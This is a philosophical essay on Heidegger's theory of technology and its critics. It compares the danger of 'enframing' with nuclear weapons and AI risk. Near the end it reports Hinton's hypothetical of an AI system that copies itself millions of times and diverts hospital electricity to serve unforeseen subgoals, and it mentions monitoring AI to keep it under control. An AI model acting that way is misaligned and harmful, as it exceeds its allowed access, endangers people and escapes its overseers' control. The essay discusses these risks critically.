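The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, a student of Herbert Marcuse, thinks people can do something, and that Heidegger's theory prevents him from seeing it. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg complains that technology "rigidifies into destiny" in Heidegger's thought. He asks whether enframing is an attitude or is built into the devices themselves. If it is an attitude, people could gain a free relation to technology without changing a single power station. Feenberg thinks a generation of environmental action has refuted that idea. If enframing is built into the devices, Heidegger ought to have criteria for better ones. For instance, Heidegger's complaint that modern technology stores up nature's powers suggests looking for a technology that does not. But Feenberg says Heidegger works at such a level of abstraction that he cannot tell electricity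 from atom bombs.

In *Questioning Technology* (1999), Feenberg proposes letting more people take part in design. Thomson recounts one of Feenberg's examples, in which early computers had text interfaces that suited the programmers who used them. As other people began to use computers, graphic interfaces represented the wider group better. Once a design is finished, the choices behind it are no longer visible, and the result looks as if it could not have been otherwise. Feenberg believes that Heidegger mistook this appearance for the nature of technology.

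Thomson replies that Feenberg exaggerates the fatalism, because the essence of technology, in Heidegger's sense, has a history and could give way to something else. Enframing may therefore be our destiny without being our fate. Thomson also objects to Feenberg's rendering of *Gelassenheit* as "resignation and passivity", and notes that Feenberg elsewhere credits Heidegger with seeing that all making includes an active letting-be. But Thomson grants that Heidegger's own suggestions probably leave no room for making technology democratic, because Heidegger had an "excessively dim view of democracy".

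The claim that technology's essence can change answers the charge that the future is closed. It is a weaker answer to Feenberg's practical complaint, because people may still be unable to bring that change about. Thomson accepts that Heidegger thinks nobody can control how things show themselves, and that trying to do so may make matters worse. More democratic design could then just involve more people in ordering things as resources. The graphic interface, for example, made computers far easier to use and so made much more available on demand.

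In one reply, *Constructivism and technology critique* (2000), Feenberg finds Heidegger's work "clouded by nostalgia" but values it for opening the way to studying everyday technical practice. In another, *The Ontic and the Ontological in Heidegger's Philosophy of Technology*, he argues that Heidegger's general account of Being cannot be separated from his judgements of particular technologies. Thomson concedes that some of these judgements are flawed, and Feenberg argues that the flaws come from the general account.

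Heidegger's own examples favour Feenberg on this point. The old bridge over the Rhine and the power plant differ in what they do to the river as well as in how people regard it. It would be strange if choosing between them did not affect how the river shows itself. As Thomson points out, Heidegger also counted a motorway interchange among the things that can put people in touch with the meanings of their world, so he did not think that only old things could do this. The debate between defenders of Heidegger's ontology and people who study particular technologies has gone on for a long time, but Li and Hu (2025) judge that it "has yielded scant results".

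### From an attitude to a practice

Hubert Dreyfus, an American interpreter of Heidegger, is more optimistic than Feenberg about attitudes. In a 1995 essay that Thomson quotes, he says that the habit of treating everything as a resource has been building up since Plato, but that "we are not stuck with it". He argues that it is only the current cultural understanding, and that people who recognise this can use technology without letting that understanding rule them. He cites Japan, where the television and the household gods might share a shelf, though this example doesn't show which of the two the family pays more attention to.

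Albert Borgmann thought that people needed practices as well as recognition, and in *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984) he gave concrete examples of the "little things". His best-known example is the wood-burning stove. It gave a household a centre, because people had to cut the wood, lay the fire and gather where it was warm. Central heating supplies the warmth without the work or the gathering. Borgmann wants people to set aside regular time for what he calls focal practices, such as cooking and sharing a proper meal, playing music or running, but he doesn't want everyone to give up central heating. The practices have to be regular because a tired person who has to decide each evening will usually choose the television.

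People can actually do these things, which is a considerable advance on Heidegger. Some of the older practices were less attractive to the people who had to do them, such as whoever got up at five to light the stove. Enframing can also easily absorb a focal practice. A runner who starts out for the morning air may end up running for the numbers on her watch. Borgmann saw that private resolve was not enough, and he argued for public support of local, labour-intensive trades alongside automated industry; Heidegger makes no proposal of this kind.

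A review of Thomson's later book, *Heidegger on Ontotheology*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees that the change Heidegger wants is no "quietist retreat" and requires changes in particular things, but allows that his thinking may not be concrete enough for purposes like Feenberg's. That objection is the hardest part of the fatalism charge to answer.

Releasement requires individuals to be able to let go of their devices, but many technologies are shared. A person who can switch off her phone still cannot let go of the electricity grid, and she would be wrong to want the local hospital to do so. The Amish succeed partly because the community decides which technologies to use and its members keep to the decision, so even Thomson's example of a free relation depends on rules.

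The younger forester is in a similar position. Suppose he comes to see that his inventory is only one way of looking at the wood, and he leaves the villagers' Easter path out of the felling plan. If the company ranks its foresters by yield, it may replace him with someone who fells the trees along the path. A legal right of way would protect the walk regardless of what the forester or his successor thought about Being. Heidegger could object that the law would only make the path one more amenity for the authorities to manage. That may well happen, but the villagers could still walk there at Easter.

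## How does this danger compare with the physical risks of technology, from the bomb to AI?

Villagers can keep a custom such as the Easter walk only if they survive, yet Heidegger ranked enframing as a greater danger than nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb three months before he lectured in Bremen, and both superpowers had set off thermonuclear explosions by the time he spoke in Munich in 1953. In Munich he said that the threat "does not come in the first instance from the potentially lethal machines", because the real threat has already reached people in their essence. In "The Thing", the first of the Bremen lectures, he said that people stare at what the bomb might do and miss the terrible thing that has already happened.

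Heidegger ranked this danger above the bomb most starkly in his *Memorial Address* of 1955. The American chemist Wendell Stanley had told a meeting of Nobel laureates that summer that chemists would soon be able to build and alter living matter at will. Heidegger saw this as an attack on human nature "compared with which the explosion of the hydrogen bomb means little". He said that an uncanny change is coming precisely if the bombs do not explode and human life goes on. He admitted that it sounds strange to say a greater danger begins once the threat of a third world war has passed. In his view, if calculation then became the only kind of thinking, people would have thrown away what makes them human.

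Thomson thinks that gene editing has made this threat more literal. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Thomson imagines that people might one day edit away, even by accident, their capacity to let things show themselves in new ways. It is hard to know what such an edit would involve, since nobody has identified a gene for this capacity.

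### Worse than the hydrogen bomb?

The ranking is easier to defend if one asks why survival matters. Few people want humanity to survive merely as a large number of healthy bodies. Suppose a government kept everyone safe and prevented every war by managing its citizens as carefully as a good farmer manages a dairy herd, and the citizens came to want only what it could supply. A reader who thinks something terrible has happened to these people already agrees with Heidegger that a catastrophe can happen even in peacetime.

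Some people who study extinction have reached a similar view by different reasoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the term "existential risk" into use in 2002, defined it to include outcomes that either wipe humanity out or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Permanent enframing would qualify if the capacity it removes is as valuable as Heidegger thinks.

Heidegger holds that revealing needs people, so a war that killed everyone would end every way of revealing at once and leave nobody to recognise the danger as danger. Enframing does not do this. In the Munich lecture, Heidegger even calls the way people belong to revealing "indestructible". If enframing cannot destroy it and hydrogen bombs can, his own premises seem to make the bombs the greater danger.

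Heidegger could answer that he is comparing how bad two losses are, not deciding which to prevent first. Someone can believe that betraying a friend is worse than dying and still look both ways before crossing the road. That answer is fair, but it removes most of the ranking's practical force, since it gives nobody a reason to worry less about the bombs. Thomson makes a similar concession in a footnote, where he compares the physical dangers to the symptoms of a disease and allows that they might kill the patient before anyone understands the cause. He wants people to work on both, and thinks Heidegger said too little about treating the symptoms.

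### The sentence about the gas chambers

Heidegger locates the danger at a level where very different things look alike. In Munich he mentioned that people can release atomic energy "either for destruction or for peaceful use", but the difference plays no part in his argument. In Bremen he had gone much further, saying that farming had become a motorised food industry and was "in essence the same as the fabrication of corpses in gas chambers", the same as starving people by blockade, and the same as manufacturing hydrogen bombs.

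When Heidegger expanded the lecture for Munich, he kept the remark about the food industry but dropped the comparison and went straight on to nitrogen, ore and uranium. The comparison became public only in 1983, when the philosopher Wolfgang Schirmacher quoted it, and the complete Bremen text appeared in Heidegger's collected works in 1994. In an exchange with Gordon in the *New York Review of Books*, Heinly remarks that Heidegger altered other texts to conceal his political opinions but apparently did not try to conceal this one. The omission is therefore poor evidence that he had changed his mind.

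The French philosopher Philippe Lacoue-Labarthe thought Heidegger was right to connect the extermination with technology, but found it scandalous that he failed to mention that the victims were overwhelmingly Jews. Vadén (2014), in *Industrial agriculture and concentration camps or the will and evil*, says that in Heidegger's passage the genocide disappears like "a drop in the sea" of the West's forgetting of Being, but also thinks the passage captures Heidegger's view of technology well.

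A defender can point out that "in essence" is a technical phrase, and that Heidegger means only that the same way of revealing made both the combine harvester and the gas chamber possible, not that they are equally wicked. Thomson gives the connection more weight. He says that Heidegger first recognised something metaphysically new in Nazi eugenics, which treated human beings themselves as objects to master and breed. Genocide would then mark the point at which enframing emerged, rather than being just another example of it. This idea is more serious than what Heidegger said in Bremen, where he included the murders in a list and mentioned neither the killers nor their victims.

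The comparison also fails on Heidegger's own terms, since people keep standing-reserve to use it. The SS exploited prisoners' labour, and even their hair, but it built the gas chambers to get rid of people, including many who could have worked. In "The Danger", Heidegger describes the victims as pieces in a stock for the manufacture of corpses, but nobody had any use for the corpses. The habit of seeing everything as a resource may help to explain the timetables and the ovens, but not why a state at war used trains and fuel to kill people it could have put to work.

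Heidegger's private notebooks make a charitable reading harder. *Anti-Semitism, Anti-Marxism, and Technophobia*, a critical study of the 1942–48 volume, quotes him as writing that the terror of ultimate nihilism is "still scarier" than the hangman's assistants and the concentration camps. He had already ranked a spiritual danger above the camps when he later made a similar comparison with the hydrogen bomb.

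### Anders and the bomb

Günther Anders (1902–1992) had studied with Heidegger in the 1920s and fled Germany in 1933. He saw the bomb itself as the central fact of the age. In *The Obsolescence of Human Beings* (1956) he wrote that the truth that all men are mortal had given way to a new one, that humanity as a whole can be killed. Like Heidegger, he denied that this technology was a mere means, but for a much simpler reason. A means serves an end, and a war that killed everybody would leave no one with ends to serve.

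Anders agreed with Heidegger that people were blind to the danger, but he thought they were blind because they could now make things whose effects they could not imagine. Someone can mourn one dead person and perhaps picture ten, but a hundred thousand deaths do not feel ten thousand times worse than ten. Anders called this mismatch the "Promethean gap". He wanted people to train their imagination until they could be as frightened as the situation warranted. He visited Hiroshima in 1958, campaigned against nuclear weapons, and corresponded with Claude Eatherly, the American pilot who had reported on the weather there before the attack.

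Heidegger asked people to look past the bomb to the way of seeing behind it, but Anders thought they had not yet faced the bomb itself. Anders's position seems stronger. He keeps Heidegger's insight that a danger can hide itself, but the danger he describes has a location and an owner, so people who see it know roughly what they would have to dismantle. His remedy also has a weakness, because frightened people do not always think well. Thomson makes this point about the present, saying that so many alarm bells are ringing that it is difficult to think at all.

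### When a crisis brings its own remedy

People often take Hölderlin's lines to mean that a crisis calls forth its own remedy. Some cases fit this reading. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow had set up a direct line and signed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests. Thomson himself says the growing recognition that the arms race could end in extinction helped produce a broad consensus against using nuclear weapons.

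The idea that danger produces rescue is a claim about what frightened people tend to do. It is true often enough to be tempting, but it is not a law, and it looks more reliable than it is because people can look back only on the crises they survived. Believing it can also make people reckless, since they have less reason to avoid danger if they expect it to produce rescue.

For Heidegger, the danger saves only when people see enframing itself as the danger. A test ban does not help them see this. People who had safely dismantled the last warhead might be further from noticing enframing than people who still feared the bomb, because they would have excellent evidence that good management works.

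### Thomson on AI

In November 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, voiced a technological version of the popular hope when he said that humanity was "on a path to self-destruction" and needed new technology if it was to flourish. Thomson quotes him and insists that rescue by AI is not what Heidegger took from Hölderlin. Thomson says OpenAI's mission was to safely create "a superintelligence that could address humanity's problems better than humanity could", and calls this a "barely displaced theological urge", a literal-minded version of Heidegger's remark that only a god can save us. But Heidegger warned people against manufacturing their own gods, however desperate they became.

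Thomson also finds religion in the fear of AI. The idea that a machine will suddenly outgrow its makers and end history seems to him a modern version of the Christian apocalypse. He compares it with the panic over the millennium bug, which came to nothing when the year 2000 arrived. This is a fairly persuasive description of how some people in the industry talk, but a weak argument about risk, because an idea with religious origins can still be true. The millennium bug is also an odd example of an imaginary danger, since programmers had spent years fixing it.

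His comparison with the atomic scientists is more useful. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard organised a petition urging President Truman to treat the atomic bomb as a last resort against Japan. Sixty-seven scientists signed it, by Thomson's count. The military classified it as secret, and Truman probably never saw it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on any AI system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Nearly 35,000 people signed it, for reasons ranging from copyright to fears about the end of the world, but the laboratories did not pause their work.

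Thomson thinks such failures show that people cannot directly control technology, because they cannot control the understanding of Being that drives it. A simpler explanation fits both cases. Szilard failed because a wartime army could silence him, and the letter failed because nobody had the power to make competing companies stop. People can sometimes correct such failures, and Thomson credits generations of activists with partly doing so for nuclear weapons.

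The book's claims about what AI can do are out of date. Thomson wrote that superintelligent AIs were "nowhere in the offing", and that machine writing would very probably stay far below the best human work for the foreseeable future. He based this partly on some dreadful philosophy jokes that GPT-4 had produced. By December 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and often completed programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Whether or not this counts as superintelligence, his reassurance no longer has a basis. He also argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that grows with the number and speed of connections in a network. He may well be right, but a machine can outdo people at many things without having a human kind of intelligence.

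His argument about what AI does to its users has lasted better. Dreyfus used to tell his students that the real danger was people becoming more like computers, rather than computers becoming more like people. Thomson imagines readers ordering custom stories in the style of their favourite authors, with themselves as the heroes. Such a story might be, charitably, "70 percent as good" as the real thing, but it would arrive almost at once, and readers might lower their expectations to match. Students might likewise decide that 70 percent was good enough for an essay. Thomson thinks such cheating is perfectly rational for anyone who has learned to see education as a way of getting the best-paid job for the least work.

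The complaint about quality depends on the 70 percent figure, and it would disappear if the machine's story were as good as the novelist's. Thomson's other complaint would remain. A reader who orders what she already likes never comes across the book she would not have thought to ask for, which might have changed her taste. A student who has a machine write her essay misses the failures through which people learn to do anything well. Better machines make this problem worse because their essays are more tempting to use.

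### A machine that cannot care

In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) grants that AI systems work and asks what they are doing when they work. He argues that training a model settles in advance what can show up as real. For example, if a model is trained to predict a number by minimising its average squared error, its best possible prediction is the mean. If half of a café's customers come at noon and half at six, a model trained this way to predict arrival times will predict three o'clock, even though nobody comes then.

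Shakeri likens this averaging to the pressure of anonymous public opinion, which Heidegger called *das Man* ("the They"). He offers the comparison as an interpretation and does not claim that the two are identical. He knows that engineers have methods that would represent both groups of customers, but he replies that these methods only improve the calculation and don't address whether calculation is appropriate. It is hard to think of anything an engineer could build that would count against this reply.

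Shakeri's main claim is that AI systems lack care, in Heidegger's sense of having something at stake in one's own existence, because they do not die. His example is a medical triage program that cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients. The program does what its designers asked, but it cannot question whether anyone should be minimising costs in triage. Shakeri therefore sees the true danger as the prospect that "we will degrade ourselves into simulated machines" by treating our own values and anxieties as quantities to optimise, rather than as the threat of a hostile machine.

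Shakeri calls the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, a pseudo-problem. He argues that nobody has to make a calculator care about human values, and that engineers should calibrate the instrument for the person responsible for using it. This does not follow from what he has said about care. His own triage program is a clear example of the alignment problem, and calling the remedy "calibration" does not make it easier to find. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Heidegger, who thought people were most captive to technology when they regarded it as a neutral instrument. Shakeri insists that every model carries a view of the world, so it is even stranger that he recommends treating one as a transparent tool.

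### Can both dangers be real?

People who fear losing control of AI can accept nearly everything Shakeri says about care and still draw the opposite conclusion. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the risks. In the scenarios of his that Thomson reports, an AI system pursues a goal that people gave it and adopts subgoals they did not foresee. For example, it might make millions of copies of itself and divert electricity from hospitals to run them. It would not need to hate anyone or have any inner life. If anything, a powerful system that cannot question its objective is more alarming than one that can. Thomson finds unforeseen subgoals fairly plausible, though he saw no evidence that AIs were inventing ultimate ends of their own.

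In 2023 most of the leaders of AI development signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone who takes that risk seriously can repeat the objection to Heidegger's ranking of the bomb, which is that extinction is permanent, while people who have become rather like computers, or their children, might recover.

Heidegger thought technology would endanger us even if the bombs never exploded, and a follower of his could reply that the same is true of AI. Suppose engineers succeed in building obedient machines that kill nobody and give everyone whatever they ask for, including stories, advice and company. This would come close to a world made up entirely of standing-reserve, and its people would have little reason to complain. Making AI safe would not prevent that outcome, and might make it more comfortable.

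Both dangers can be real at once, since the physical risks concern whether people will survive and Heidegger's danger concerns what living people will be able to see. The remedies may sometimes conflict. Keeping AI under control probably requires registering computer chips and constantly monitoring what the systems do, which Heidegger would regard as more ordering. A pause would suit both camps better, since it would give engineers time to make the systems safer and everyone else time to think.

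When the two compete for attention, the physical danger usually has to come first. If the younger forester sees smoke, he should put out the fire before he reflects on his inventory. The firefighters will save both the timber and the Easter path, and they may well use maps from that same inventory to find their way. But putting out the fire will not teach him to see the wood as anything other than timber.
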